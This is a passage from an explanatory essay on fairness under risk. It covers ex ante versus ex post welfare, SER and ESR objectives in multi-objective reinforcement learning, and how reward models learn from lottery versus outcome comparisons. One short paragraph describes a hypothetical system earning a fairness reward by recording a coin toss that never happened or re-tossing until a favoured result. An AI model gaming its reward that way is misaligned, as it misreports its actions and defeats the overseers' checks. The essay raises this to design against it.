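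The middle position gives everyone the same risk and causes the fewest collisions. Moving the car towards the vehicle with fewer people saves lives on average, but makes the lone driver's risk three times as high as anyone else's. On average, participants moved the car that way, and moved it further when the difference in numbers was greater. They also gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one person in it. So they accepted unequal risks and more collisions to make the worst collisions less likely. We can't tell from this task whether they wanted fewer expected deaths or especially feared accidents with many victims, because either motive would lead them to move the car the same way.

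Participants made much the same choices when they imagined themselves inside the self-driving car, although moving away from the middle increased their own risk. A follow-up study confirmed that people understood this. In earlier surveys by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan about crashes that were certain to happen, people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more pedestrians, but preferred not to buy one. People may be more generous with a tiny risk than with certain death. It is also easy to be generous when the risk is imaginary, as it was for all these participants.

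*The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025) extended the research to almost 11,000 participants in eight culturally different countries. The vast majority in every country chose not to minimize the probability of an accident, and preferences were "strikingly similar" across cultural zones. In the Moral Machine experiment, by contrast, countries fell into three groups that differed in how strongly they favoured, for example, the young over the old. The German driving task did not specify anyone's age, so part of this contrast may come from the subject of the questions rather than from the presence of risk.

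People seem to protect equal chances when they divide lottery tickets and to give them up when they position a car, but this contrast also calls for caution because the studies differ in other ways. In the basic ticket experiment, one family wins $10 whatever the participant does, so equal chances don't reduce the amount donated. On the road, equal risks can mean more deaths. The ticket experiment also involved two families with equal claims and a real donation, while the driving studies involved groups of different sizes and imaginary deaths.

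The trolley studies come closer to changing only the uncertainty, and a small amount of risk hardly affected the answers. But different people judged the certain and the risky versions, and neither version let them give everyone an equal chance. A cleaner test, which none of these experiments ran, would show the same people the same case twice, with the same stakes. They could first compare prospects A and B, knowing the probabilities, and then compare final results, such as Ann treated and Bob not, or both slightly better.

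## Where a learning system's objective takes the average

Reinforcement learning lets a system try actions and adjusts it towards those that earn more reward. Fair chances affect what the system learns only if the objective includes them, so whoever writes the objective has to decide where to take the average.

In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) imagine a logistics company that trains a system to complete as many deliveries as possible. The total goes up, but service to some areas gets worse because deliveries elsewhere are easier. When the engineers increase the reward for the neglected areas, service gets worse in other areas instead. If an objective adds up rewards with equal weights, 10 for one customer and 0 for another scores higher than 4 for each. Fan and colleagues therefore replace the sum with a function that gives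 weight to balance.

### The same choice under other names

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the reward is a list of numbers instead of a single one. Each number can stand for a goal, such as speed or comfort, or for a person. A policy is the system's rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, and an episode is one run of the task from start to finish. Let R be the list of everyone's total rewards in an episode, and let u be a function that turns this list into one score. Researchers in the field use two objectives:

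- scalarized expected return (SER) = u(E[R])
- expected scalarized return (ESR) = E[u(R)]

Scalarised expected returns (SER) averages each person's reward across episodes and then applies the utility function u, so it is an ex ante evaluation. Expected scalarised returns (ESR) applies u to each episode and then averages the results, so it is ex post. If u is a sum of concave functions of each person's reward, SER is the ex ante prioritarian formula, which *FairDICE* (2025) uses as its training objective.

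The two objectives agree for every policy only if u is a weighted sum, possibly plus a constant. To see why, take any two lists of rewards, x and y, and a policy that leads to x with probability p and to y otherwise. If SER and ESR are equal, then

u(px + (1 − p)y) = p × u(x) + (1 − p) × u(y)

This must hold for every x, y and p, so u must follow a straight line between any two points. Functions that favour balance are usually concave. If u is concave, SER is never lower than ESR, and the difference can change which policy is best.

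### One balanced action and two lopsided ones

Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *AETDICE*, give a small example in which the two objectives select different policies. The system has three actions, and u is the logarithm of Nash welfare, which multiplies people's rewards together:

u(R) = log R₁ + log R₂ = log(R₁ × R₂)

If the two rewards go to Ann and Bob, the example looks like this:

| Policy | Ann and Bob receive | SER | ESR |
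|---|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 9 and 1 | log 9 | log 9 |
| Always action 2 | 4 and 4 | log 16 | log 16 |
| Always action 3 | 1 and 9 | log 9 | log 9 |
| Action 1 or 3, with equal chances | 9 and 1, or 1 and 9 | log 25 | log 9 |

The mixture gives each person an expected reward of 5, so its SER is log(5 × 5) = log 25. But every episode ends with 9 for one person and 1 for the other, so its ESR is log(9 × 1) = log 9. The mixture therefore scores highest under SER, while the balanced action scores highest under ESR.

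A weighted sum never selects the balanced action, which gives Ann and Bob 4 each. Actions 1 and 3 give them an average of 5 each, so at least one of those two actions scores higher than the balanced one whatever the weights. The logistics company's engineers could therefore keep adjusting the weights without getting balanced service.

Fan and colleagues use a different form of Nash welfare, the geometric mean, which for two people is √(R₁ × R₂). Under SER the choice of form makes no difference, because both forms rank expected rewards in the same order. Under ESR it can change which action ranks higher. Suppose another action has an equal chance of giving both people 9 or both people 1. Its average logarithm is log 9, which is lower than the balanced action's log 16. But its average geometric mean is 5, which is higher than the balanced action's 4. The logarithmic version is an ex post prioritarian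 rule, while the geometric mean gives Fleurbaey's expected equally distributed equivalent. A developer who takes logarithms for convenience therefore also makes the system more averse to risks that people share.

### What each objective requires of the system

Standard reinforcement learning improves a policy one decision at a time, choosing the action that leads to the most reward from the current situation onwards. This doesn't work for SER, because the value of an action depends on what the policy does everywhere else. If the system always takes action 1, Ann expects 9 and Bob expects 1. Taking action 3 slightly more often then raises the score, but it lowers the score if the system already takes actions 1 and 3 half the time each. Kim and colleagues therefore optimize the whole policy at once, by choosing how often the system should reach each situation and take each action there.

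Under SER, the best policy may also have to be random. In the example, every policy that always takes the same action scores at most log 16, while the mixture scores log 25. In ordinary reinforcement learning with a single reward, there is always a deterministic policy at least as good as any random one.

ESR can evaluate each complete episode separately, but the system then has to track what people have already received. Suppose Ann got 2 before the system chose among the three actions. The final rewards would be 11 and 1, 6 and 4, or 3 and 9, with products of 11, 24 and 27. The best choice is now action 3, although the available actions haven't changed.

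To handle this, Kim and colleagues add the rewards so far to the system's description of its situation. They then reward each action by how much it raises the score:

new reward = u(rewards so far + reward from this action) − u(rewards so far)

These increases add up to the score of the whole episode, so ordinary methods can maximize ESR. But a system that learns from a fixed set of records now needs examples of many combinations of situations and earlier rewards, which can be much harder to collect.

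Kim and colleagues compared the objectives in a simulation where a taxi that can carry only one passenger at a time has 50 steps to serve two groups in different parts of a grid. The ESR policy served both groups in every episode. The SER policy served only one group per episode, chosen at random. In one case, the taxi had made three deliveries for the first group by step 25. The ESR policy then switched to the second group, while the SER policy kept serving the first. The SER policy sticks to the result of an earlier lottery, as Machina's mother did when she refused her son a second toss.

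Kim and colleagues cite the view that SER suits policies that run many times and ESR suits a single run. But it also matters whether the same people are affected each time. Suppose Ann and Bob go through the three-action example 100 times. The random mixture gives each of them about 500 in total, typically within 40 either way, while the balanced action gives each exactly 400. Someone who judges these final totals ex post will prefer the mixture to the balanced action, and will prefer taking turns to both because it guarantees each person 500. But if different people are affected each time, nobody who receives 1 gets a later turn. An ex post objective therefore depends on where an episode ends, and a designer who resets the record every day will miss unfairness that builds up over a year.

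### An objective with a curve at both levels

Kim and colleagues also propose a general objective that includes SER and ESR as special cases:

value = G(E[F(R)])

The function F applies to the rewards in each episode, and G applies to the resulting averages. The objective is scalarised expected returns (SER) if F leaves the rewards unchanged, and expected scalarised returns (ESR) if G only adds up the averages. If F and G are both nonlinear, the objective can depend on both realized and expected outcomes.

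One family of these objectives has a setting s between 0 and 1. F turns each person's reward x into (xˢ − 1)/s, and G applies a second curve that becomes stronger as s rises. At s = 0 the objective is ESR with logarithms, and at s = 1 all the curvature is in G, as in SER. In the three-action example, the balanced action and the mixture of 9 and 1 tie at s = ½, where the objective depends only on the average square root of each person's reward, which is 2 for both. The balanced action scores higher when s is below ½, and the mixture scores higher when s is above it. In the taxi simulation, trips that served only one group gradually became more common as s increased.

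We apply the same idea to the hospital's four prospects, using square roots for both F and G. D, the usual division, scores 2.21. B, the coin toss, and C, the untried method, score 2 each, and A, giving the drug to Ann, scores 1.41. This objective therefore rewards both caution and equal chances, but it gives B and C the same score because F is applied to each patient separately. Like the weighted mixtures, it violates ex ante Pareto by ranking D above C, and statewise dominance by ranking B above improved A.

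### How closely a system can approach each objective

So far the system has known its options in advance. *Fair Prophets* (Dütting, Feldman and Molina, 2026) studies a system that learns people's needs one at a time. The system has one unit of a resource to share among n people. When each person arrives, it learns how much that person would gain from the whole unit and gives them a share, which it can't take back. The paper compares this system with a "prophet" who knows everyone's needs from the start.

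They measure welfare with a parameter α that controls how much inequality matters:

W(u) = ((u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α))/n)^(1/(1−α))

At α = 0 this is average utility, at α = ½ it is the square-root version of the equally distributed equivalent, and at α = 1 it is the geometric mean. As α grows, it approaches the utility of the worst-off person. The ex ante model maximizes W(E[u]), and the ex post model maximizes E[W(u)].

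The table shows the fraction of the prophet's welfare that the best system can guarantee in the worst case. In some versions the system knows the probabilities of different needs, and in others it has only a limited number of past examples.

| Concern for inequality | Ex ante, known probabilities | Ex ante, examples only | Ex post, known probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| α between 0 and 1 | 1/2 | A small fixed fraction | At least 0.193 |
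| α = 1 | 1/2 | A small fixed fraction | 1 |
| α above 1 | 1/2 | 1/n | 1/n |

A guarantee of 1/n is weak, because the system can achieve it by giving everyone an equal share without considering their needs. With 100 people, the guarantee is only 1% of what the prophet could achieve.

The ex ante guarantee of 1/2 extends a classic 1977 result that a system maximizing total utility can always get at least half of what a prophet gets. That result holds however people's utilities are weighted. A system can also reach any mixture of two policies' expected utilities by choosing randomly between them. Dütting and colleagues use these two facts to show that, for any set of expected utilities the prophet can achieve, the system can get arbitrarily close to giving everyone half as much. It can therefore reach half the prophet's welfare for every α.

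The change at α = 1 occurs because, above that value, large gains for some people can no longer make up for others having very little. Suppose one person has a utility of 1 and another has 100. Welfare is about 30 at α = ½ and about 2 at α = 2. If the better-off person's utility rises to 10,000, welfare at α = ½ rises to about 2,550, but at α = 2 it stays just below 2, and no further gain for that person would lift it above 2. So above α = 1, the system has to identify who will be hardest to help. In the ex post model, it must choose how much to give before everyone's needs are known, and even knowing the probabilities isn't enough. In the ex ante model, knowing the probabilities is enough, but having examples isn't. Dütting and colleagues describe a group in which everyone except one person has a tiny chance of an enormous gain. That one person needs nearly all of the resource, but in any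 limited set of examples everyone will probably look the same.

In the ex post model, α = 1 is a special case in which needs have no effect on which shares are best, because the geometric mean multiplies everyone's share by their need. An equal split is therefore always optimal, and the system does as well as the prophet.

These guarantees compare each system with a prophet who has the same objective. A designer can learn from them how hard each objective is to approach when needs arrive one by one, but not which objective treats people better. The guarantees are also worst-case results, so a hospital with typical patients could do much better than 1/n.

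An ex post objective can be hard to optimize even when nothing is uncertain. Fan and colleagues prove that maximizing expected Nash welfare is "APX-hard", which means that no efficient method can always get arbitrarily close to the best result unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. Their proof uses a system that hands out indivisible items one at a time. In each situation, the system has one item to give, and each action gives it to a different person. Finding the best policy is then the same as finding the allocation with the highest Nash welfare, which computer scientists already knew to be hard.

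Under the ex ante objective, the system can give each person a probability of getting each item. In expected utility, a half chance of an item counts the same as half the item, so the system doesn't have to search through every way of allocating whole items. Fan and colleagues note that efficient methods exist for this version when the number of situations is manageable. This is consistent with Kim and colleagues' method of adding past rewards to the system's situation, because the number of possible records of past rewards can grow exponentially with the number of items.

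A problem that is hard to solve in the worst case can still have good solutions in practice. Fan and colleagues' learning method did substantially better than weighted sums in two simulations. But a developer might choose the ex ante objective because it is easier to compute, which is not a moral reason to choose it.

### The dispute over which order is fair

Fan and colleagues prefer ESR because they don't want to call a policy fair if it is unfair in every episode and fair only on average. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*. They write that expected welfare "cannot theoretically ensure fairness" because the welfare function is nonlinear, and that a system must maximize the welfare of expected returns instead.

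They use the generalized Gini welfare function, which weights people by rank. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that putting all the weight on the worst-off person turns it into Rawls's rule. The scores below for the hospital's prospects use the same weights as before, ¾ for the worse-off patient and ¼ for the other.

| Prospect | Welfare of expected returns | Expected welfare |
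|---|---|---|
| A: whole course to Ann | 1 | 1 |
| B: coin toss for the whole course | 2 | 1 |
| C: untried method, works for both or neither | 2 | 2 |
| D: usual division, 1.5 each | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The welfare of expected returns gives B the highest score although B always leaves one patient with nothing, so it doesn't ensure fairness in the sense that Fan and colleagues care about. Expected welfare separates B from C but ranks B no higher than A, so a system that maximizes it could give the drug to Ann instead of Bob every time this choice arises. This supports part of Siddique and colleagues' claim, but each objective ensures only the kind of fairness it measures. Both scores use the same nonlinear function, and its nonlinearity explains why they differ but doesn't determine which one is right.

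Siddique and colleagues' method doesn't maximize the objective they defend. They track the rewards so far and reward each action by how much it raises the welfare score, much as Kim and colleagues do for ESR. They prove that these rewards add up, on average, to E[W(R)], the expected welfare they reject, minus a constant. They then treat maximizing this as equivalent to maximizing W(E[R]), but for prospect B, E[W(R)] is 1 and W(E[R]) is 2.

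Tests of the method averaged the rewards across episodes before applying the welfare function, so the system was trained ex post and evaluated ex ante. In a simulation of harvesting four crops, the method raised one system's total reward from about 700 to 804, but its reward from the worst crop only rose from 0.01 to 0.03. A system trained from the start on the Gini function got 52 from its worst crop and 483 in total. The method may be an easy way to improve an existing system, but in this simulation it did almost nothing for the worst crop.

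### Random policies as a form of fairness

Some researchers use a random policy to share influence among people. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, have a language model write a statement on behalf of people who disagree. They choose a lottery over statements that maximizes the Nash welfare of people's expected utilities. If two people want only statement X and a third wants only statement Y, the lottery gives X probability 2/3 and Y probability 1/3. Maximizing the sum of utilities would always select X.

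Blair and Larson prove that such a lottery is in the "ex ante core", meaning that no group could take its proportional share of the probability, assign it to statements it prefers, and make some of its members better off in expectation and none worse off. In the example, the third person's share is 1/3, and the lottery already gives Y that much probability.

The people affected will still receive only one statement. If it is X, the third person gets nothing from having had a 1/3 chance of Y, unless the chance itself matters. When Blair and Larson want a single consensus statement, they use a different objective and look for the statement that leaves the least satisfied person as satisfied as possible.

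*First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis et al., 2026) finds a similar advantage for randomness in lending. It measures unfairness as the gap between groups' expected utilities. On a German credit dataset, random lending rules produced smaller gaps for the same lender profit than rules that approved everyone above a fixed score. The distinction between expected and realized results matters less for large groups, because a group's average result will usually be close to its expectation. It still matters for individual applicants, because equal group averages don't help someone who was refused a loan.

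A language model that has learned from many people's judgments can also act as a lottery among them. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a model trained by the usual feedback method, if its users ask the same mix of questions that its raters saw. The model's average effect on each person is the same as if it answered every question by picking a rater at random and following that rater's choice. The result assumes that the model picks its answers at random, in proportion to what it has learned. If developers make it always give the highest-scoring answer, the minority's choices lose their share of the answers.

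Research on fair division offers a way to limit a lottery's possible outcomes. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* describes "best-of-both-worlds" methods, which require exact fairness in expectation and approximate fairness in every outcome. For example, nobody may envy anyone else's chances, and after the draw any envy must disappear if we ignore one item that the other person received. This limit is useful when there are many items to divide, but it doesn't help Bob, because he has no reason to envy Ann if we ignore the single course of the drug.

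### Whether limits on harm apply to each result

Developers can also set a limit on how badly a system may treat anyone. Wojtowicz and colleagues start from a weighted sum of utilities, which they justify with Harsanyi's theorem, and add a floor for each person. Their model chooses between two answers, y and y′, to each question. Person n's welfare is

Uₙ = E[(uₙ(y) − uₙ(y′)) × (P(y) − ½)]

where P(y) is the probability that the model picks y. This measures how much better or worse off the person is, on average, than if the model had chosen every answer by tossing a fair coin. The average covers the model's own random choices and all the questions it will face. The floor therefore applies to expected utility and doesn't limit how badly someone can do in any particular outcome.

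Suppose the model only has to decide whether Ann or Bob gets the drug, which is worth 4 to either of them. If it picks Ann with probability p, her welfare is 4(p − ½) and Bob's is 4(½ − p). The harm limit sets a floor of 0 for both patients, so p must be ½, a coin toss. This rules out always giving the drug to Ann, but Bob still gets nothing half the time.

Averaging over questions allows many small benefits to offset a serious harm. If a person loses 10 on one question in 100 and gains 0.2 on each of the others, the average is a gain of about 0.1 per question, which satisfies a requirement that the average be at least 0. Developers who want to prevent rare disasters therefore need a different limit.

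The floors can still protect people whom a plain sum would neglect. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested them on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared language models' answers. Without floors, some people did worse than they would have with random answers, whether the system maximized the sum, used ordinary feedback training or followed a randomly chosen person. With floors, nobody's expected welfare fell below the chosen level, because the system gave extra weight to people who would otherwise have fallen below it. This lowered average welfare, mostly because a small number of people had preferences that were hard to satisfy without making others worse off.

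Suppose that, under prospects A to D, no patient may fall more than 0.5 below the average utility of 2 that each would get from random choices. If this limit applies to expected utility, it rules out only A, which leaves Bob 2 below that average. If it applies to utility in every final outcome, it rules out A, B and C, because each of them can leave someone with nothing. Only D remains, and both patients expect less from it than from B or C.

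## What a reward model can learn from lotteries and from outcomes

A system needs scores whether it averages first or weighs first. If those scores come from human judgments, the system may learn different things from comparisons of outcomes than from comparisons of lotteries. Judges who compare only outcomes may not reveal how much worse they consider a harm than a missed benefit, or how much they value a fair chance.

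### How much risk the system accepts

Suppose a system can act on a user's request or do nothing. Acting usually helps the user but sometimes harms a bystander. Judges who see finished results will rank "user helped" above "nothing done", and "nothing done" above "bystander harmed". These rankings are ordinal feedback, which shows only the order of the results. Cardinal feedback also shows how large the differences are.

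Two sets of invented scores show why the differences matter:

| Harm to the bystander | User helped | Nothing done | Bystander harmed | The system acts if the risk of harm is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 1 | 0 | −9 | 10% |
| Severe | 1 | 0 | −99 | 1% |

If p is the probability of harm, acting has an expected score of (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−9) = 1 − 10p, which is above 0 when p is below 10%. With −99 in place of −9, the expected score is 1 − 100p, and the limit falls to 1%. The order of the results is the same in both rows, so a developer who knew only the order could build a system that takes ten times as much risk as the judges would allow.

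*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar example in a proof. A safe action scores 0, and a risky one has an equal chance of winning some amount or losing 10. The risky action is better on average if the win is worth 11 and worse if the win is worth 9. In both cases, judges who never make mistakes rank the win above the safe result and the safe result above the loss, so even unlimited comparisons of these results can't show which action is better.

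We can settle the bystander case with a single comparison between lotteries, by asking the judge whether the system should do nothing or act with a 5% risk of harm. Acting has an expected score of 0.5 if the harm counts as −9 and −4 if it counts as −99, so the answer shows which row of the table is closer to the judge's view. More generally, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that if someone satisfies the expected-utility axioms, their comparisons of lotteries determine the value of every possible course of events, apart from the zero and the unit of the scale. Even error-free comparisons of outcomes don't provide enough information to find the best policy when chance affects the results.

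People also reveal these values in ordinary decisions. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, consider an emergency doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. When the tests leave some doubt, the doctor treats patients whose probability of a heart attack is above some cut-off, and that cut-off reveals how the doctor weighs an unnecessary treatment against a missed heart attack. If tests always gave a definite answer, every doctor would treat exactly the patients who were having heart attacks, and we would learn nothing about this trade-off.

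Laidlaw and Russell prove that no number of decisions made under certainty is enough to find the cut-off, but a modest number made under uncertainty can be. If cases of every probability are equally common, their formula implies that 74 decisions will locate a cut-off to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, as long as it isn't very close to 0 or 1. If cases near the cut-off are a tenth as common, it takes ten times as many decisions. Learning the cut-off this way can work even for some doctors who make systematic mistakes, such as ignoring part of a patient's record. But it assumes that we know the probabilities the doctor faced, and that the doctor was trying to minimize expected loss.

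### Whether choice noise reveals strength of preference

Defenders of ordinary comparisons can reply that real judges aren't perfectly consistent. The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that people choose the better of two results more reliably when the gap between them is larger, so the size of the gap can be inferred from how often they choose it. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons with this kind of noise contain more information than perfect ones. If the formula is exactly right and data are unlimited, outcome-level comparisons are enough to find the best policy. They add that this result depends heavily on the precise form of the noise.

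The bystander example shows how little help the noise can be in practice. By our own calculation, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts these choices:

| Judges choose | If harm counts as −9 | If harm counts as −99 |
|---|---|---|
| "User helped" over "nothing done" | 73% | 73% |
| "Nothing done" over "bystander harmed" | 99.99% | Practically 100% |
| Acting with a 5% risk of harm over doing nothing | 62% | 2% |

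Finished results could distinguish the two cases only in the second row. If the harm counts as −9, about one answer in 8,100 will favour harming the bystander. A developer would need about 24,000 comparisons to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such answer.

Accidental errors by judges would hide the difference between a harm of −9 and a harm of −99 when they compare outcomes. If judges press the wrong button 1% of the time, they choose "nothing done" over "bystander harmed" in about 99% of comparisons in both cases. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these answers scores either harm at about −4.6, and the resulting system acts whenever the risk is below about 17.5%. Answers to the lottery-level question still differ, with about 62% of judges choosing to act when the harm is −9 and 3% when it is −99.

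A developer can estimate a large gap in severity more accurately by adding intermediate results, such as a bruise or a broken arm. Judges will disagree more often about results that are close in severity, and the small gaps between these results can be added up to estimate the large one. But a harm as bad as −99 requires many steps, and the formula has to hold at each of them.

Differences between people can also lead a reward model to score an option higher when it is worse on average. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes a population in which 70% slightly prefer one option and 30% strongly prefer the other. If the first group gains 1 from its favourite and the second group loses 10 from it, the average effect is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3. But about 51% of answers favour that option, because the first group chooses it 73% of the time and the second almost never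 does. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled answers therefore gives it the higher score. The result would be the same if the second group lost 1,000, because that group already rejects the option almost every time.

Aouad and colleagues propose a method that uses only the majority's choice between each pair of options. They prove that it recovers the order of the population's average utilities if people's differences from the average are symmetric. In tests with simulated people, it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. It wouldn't help in the 70/30 example, where the differences aren't symmetric and the majority favours the worse option.

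### Asking people how much they care

Developers can also ask directly how strong a preference is. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue that developers need to do this even for ordinary chatbots. They imagine two improved versions of a language model. One corrects a dangerous error in a medical answer, which is worth 100. The other improves the style of two other answers, worth 0.2 each. The second version wins two of the three comparisons, although the first is much better overall.

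Choosing between the two versions means choosing between lotteries, because the developer doesn't know which question a user will ask next. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method based only on ordinal comparisons can always find the version the developer would prefer. They also reject the reply that noise in people's choices reveals how strong their preferences are. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake and safe medical advice over dangerous advice, so the percentages make the two improvements look equally important. Also, real datasets usually contain only one comparison of each pair, which isn't enough to calculate a percentage.

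Five judges instead said how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. They gave over 25,000 amounts and said each took roughly 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with a 56% lower squared error than a model trained on choices alone. This shows that the choices left out much of what the judges expressed in money. It is a less independent test of the method itself, because the first model was trained on the same kind of answer it was predicting.

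Nobody actually paid. The approach also assumes that $5 is worth five times as much as $1, which may be reasonable for improvements to a chatbot's answers. The assumption is less plausible for serious harms, because how much people can pay to avoid a death depends on their wealth.

Response times are easier to collect, and they carry information about the strength of a preference because people tend to choose faster when they feel strongly. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) compares response times only within similar groups of answers, such as those from one person, because some people are quicker than others. In simulations, it needed 61–83% as much data as an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to perform equally well. But difficult wording also slows people down, so a long pause doesn't always mean a weak preference.

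Comparing groups of different sizes can sometimes replace probabilities. For example, we could ask whether it is better to help 20 users and harm one bystander or to do nothing. If scores add up across people, helping the users is worth 20 − 9 = 11 when the harm is moderate and 20 − 99 = −79 when it is severe, so comparing realized outcomes distinguishes the two harms as well as a lottery would. However, a contractualist who refuses to add up small benefits would choose to do nothing in both cases, and so would seem to be reporting a severe harm even when it is moderate.

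Even a perfect measure of strength might not match the utilities inferred from choices between lotteries. Ann, who is cautious, has a well-being of 1 in the middle of three states of health but finds that state as good as an even chance of 4 or 0. If she reports her well-being accurately, a system that averages the reports will value the gamble at 2 and the middle state at 1, so it will gamble on her behalf although she is indifferent. Comparisons between lotteries would put the middle state at 2 and avoid this mistake. But a developer who wants to measure how well Ann's life goes, and to set the system's attitude to risk separately, would have a reason to prefer her reports of well-being.

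### Why no reward can favour the coin toss

More precise scores can't capture Diamond's preference for tossing a coin over giving the drug to either patient outright. Let r(Ann) be the score for "Ann treated" and r(Bob) the score for "Bob treated". A system that maximizes expected reward values a fair toss at

½ × r(Ann) + ½ × r(Bob)

If the toss scores higher than treating Ann outright, r(Bob) must be greater than r(Ann). If it also scores higher than treating Bob outright, r(Ann) must be greater than r(Bob). Both can't be true, so no pair of scores ranks the toss above both outright choices. The proof doesn't depend on how the developer obtained the scores, and it works for biased coins too. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) traces the use of a single number per outcome to the independence axiom, which Diamond rejected for social choices.

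Lottery-level data alone won't solve the problem. Suppose judges compare the toss with treating Ann outright, and equally often with treating Bob outright, and choose the toss 90% of the time in both cases. We fit scores for the two outcomes and value the toss at their average. If d = r(Ann) − r(Bob), the Bradley-Terry formula gives

- P(toss preferred to Ann) = 1/(1 + exp(d/2))
- P(toss preferred to Bob) = 1/(1 + exp(−d/2))

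These two predicted probabilities always add up to 100%, so raising one towards 90% lowers the other towards 10%. The observed probabilities add up to 180%. The best fit is d = 0, which predicts that judges choose the toss 50% of the time. A developer who looked only at the fitted model might conclude that the judges had no preference or were answering carelessly.

Many reward models for chatbots can avoid this difficulty because they score the text of a response, so "Toss a coin for the drug" gets its own score. If judges choose it over either alternative 90% of the time, the formula scores it about 2.2 higher than each. Dickerson and colleagues' fine-tuned models could learn to choose the coin in the kidney cases because it was one of the listed options. The proof applies when the system makes the random choice itself, or when the reward model's input shows only which patient received the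 drug.

### Recording the procedure or scoring the whole policy

One remedy follows Broome's proposal to count the fair chance as part of the outcome. If "Ann treated after a fair toss" and "Bob treated after a fair toss" each score 2.2, and treating either patient without a toss scores 0, the toss has an expected score of 2.2. The model then correctly predicts the judges' 90% preference for the toss, and the developer can use ordinary training methods.

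This remedy needs more data, because the developer must learn scores for four results instead of two. If the odds can vary, a win at 60:40 may need a different score from a win at 50:50. Judges must also see cases where a toss is inappropriate, or the system may toss a coin to choose between a dying patient and someone with a headache.

The record of the toss must also be reliable. A system that receives a reward of 2.2 for anything recorded as a fair toss can earn it by recording a toss that never took place, or by tossing until Ann wins and reporting only the last result. The hospital would need to run the toss outside the system's control.

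Another remedy is to have judges compare whole policies and to train a model on their comparisons to score each policy. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) combines comparisons of single runs with comparisons of occupancy measures, which describe how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. But the method still learns an ordinary reward function, so the proof about the coin toss still applies. To favour the toss, the score must be a nonlinear function of people's chances. Epstein and Segal's quadratic formula meets this requirement, but it can violate statewise dominance, and the developer has to optimize the whole policy at once.

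Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, show how people can compare policies for a real problem. They object to asking which of two patients should get an organ, because the answer mixes up the goals of a transplant system with the means of achieving them. Their participants instead compared the results of different policies for the whole system:

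| Measure | Average weight |
|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor | 0.37 |
| Survival for one year on the waiting list | 0.28 |
| Transplants within one year | 0.12 |
| Transplant rate for patients with a biological disadvantage | 0.10 |
| Transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities | 0.09 |
| Distance travelled by each heart | 0.04 |

The 26 participants came from academic communities and answered about 40 questions each. The fitted weights predicted 76% of their answers to new questions, or 80% when the researchers left out answers of "too close to call". Zilberstein and colleagues trained an allocation policy on the average weights and tested it on historical US data. Measured by those weights, it achieved 95% of the value of a policy with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the current US policy. The transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities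 rose from 58.8% to 66.2%, although hearts travelled further. A simple policy that gave each heart to the patient expected to gain the most years of life reached 92%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on balancing the six measures.

Zilberstein and colleagues call these "outcome-level" preferences, but they are preferences about groups' transplant rates, not single finished results. A group's rate is close to the chance that one of its members gets a heart, so the participants were partly comparing how policies distribute chances. The questions couldn't show whether the same kinds of patients within a group always went without a heart.

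The model also adds up the six measures with fixed weights, so raising a disadvantaged group's transplant rate by one point is worth the same whether the rate starts at 20% or 80%. Someone who wants to help the group most when its chances are worst can't express that preference. Zilberstein and colleagues justify the simplification by proving that, without some such restriction, the information needed to find the best policy can grow exponentially with the number of measures. They also gave participants' answers and written explanations to language models, which could use more complicated rules. None of the language models predicted new answers better than the weighted sum did. But only 13 people had written explanations, so this is limited evidence that a nonlinear rule wouldn't have fitted better.

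### When the two formats agree

Both formats lead to the same choice when the system knows exactly what each action will do, because it then only needs to know how the results rank. They also agree under uncertainty if the judges maximize expected utility, the descriptions include everything the judges care about, and the developer correctly measures how much better the judges consider one outcome than another. As Lambert notes, people's preferences also drift over time, and neither format protects against that.

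Comparisons between outcomes can capture a dislike of inequality if judges see what happens to everyone. A judge who sees only Ann's result will prefer 4 to 1.5, but one who also sees that Bob gets nothing in the first case and 1.5 in the second may prefer the equal division. A reward model can learn this preference, and a system that averages the model's scores will then evaluate inequality ex post.

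Even with a complete, error-free ranking of such results, a developer couldn't tell whether the judges followed the ex post prioritarian rule or Fleurbaey's criterion. For a fixed group, Fleurbaey's criterion in effect squares the prioritarian score of each outcome before averaging. Squaring never changes which of two positive scores is larger, so the two rules rank all finished distributions identically. But the prioritarian rule ranks the usual division (D) above the untried method (C), and Fleurbaey's criterion ranks C above D, so the developer could find out by asking the judges to choose between C and D.

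The experiments with lottery tickets and shared payoffs suggest that many people care about both chances and results. But no study appears to have trained one reward model on comparisons of lotteries and another on comparisons of outcomes for the same fairness problem, then compared the resulting systems. The coin-toss proof shows that a difference must arise if judges prefer the toss and the developer keeps that preference, but it doesn't show how often that difference would matter in real applications.

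### Misread probabilities and the wording of the question

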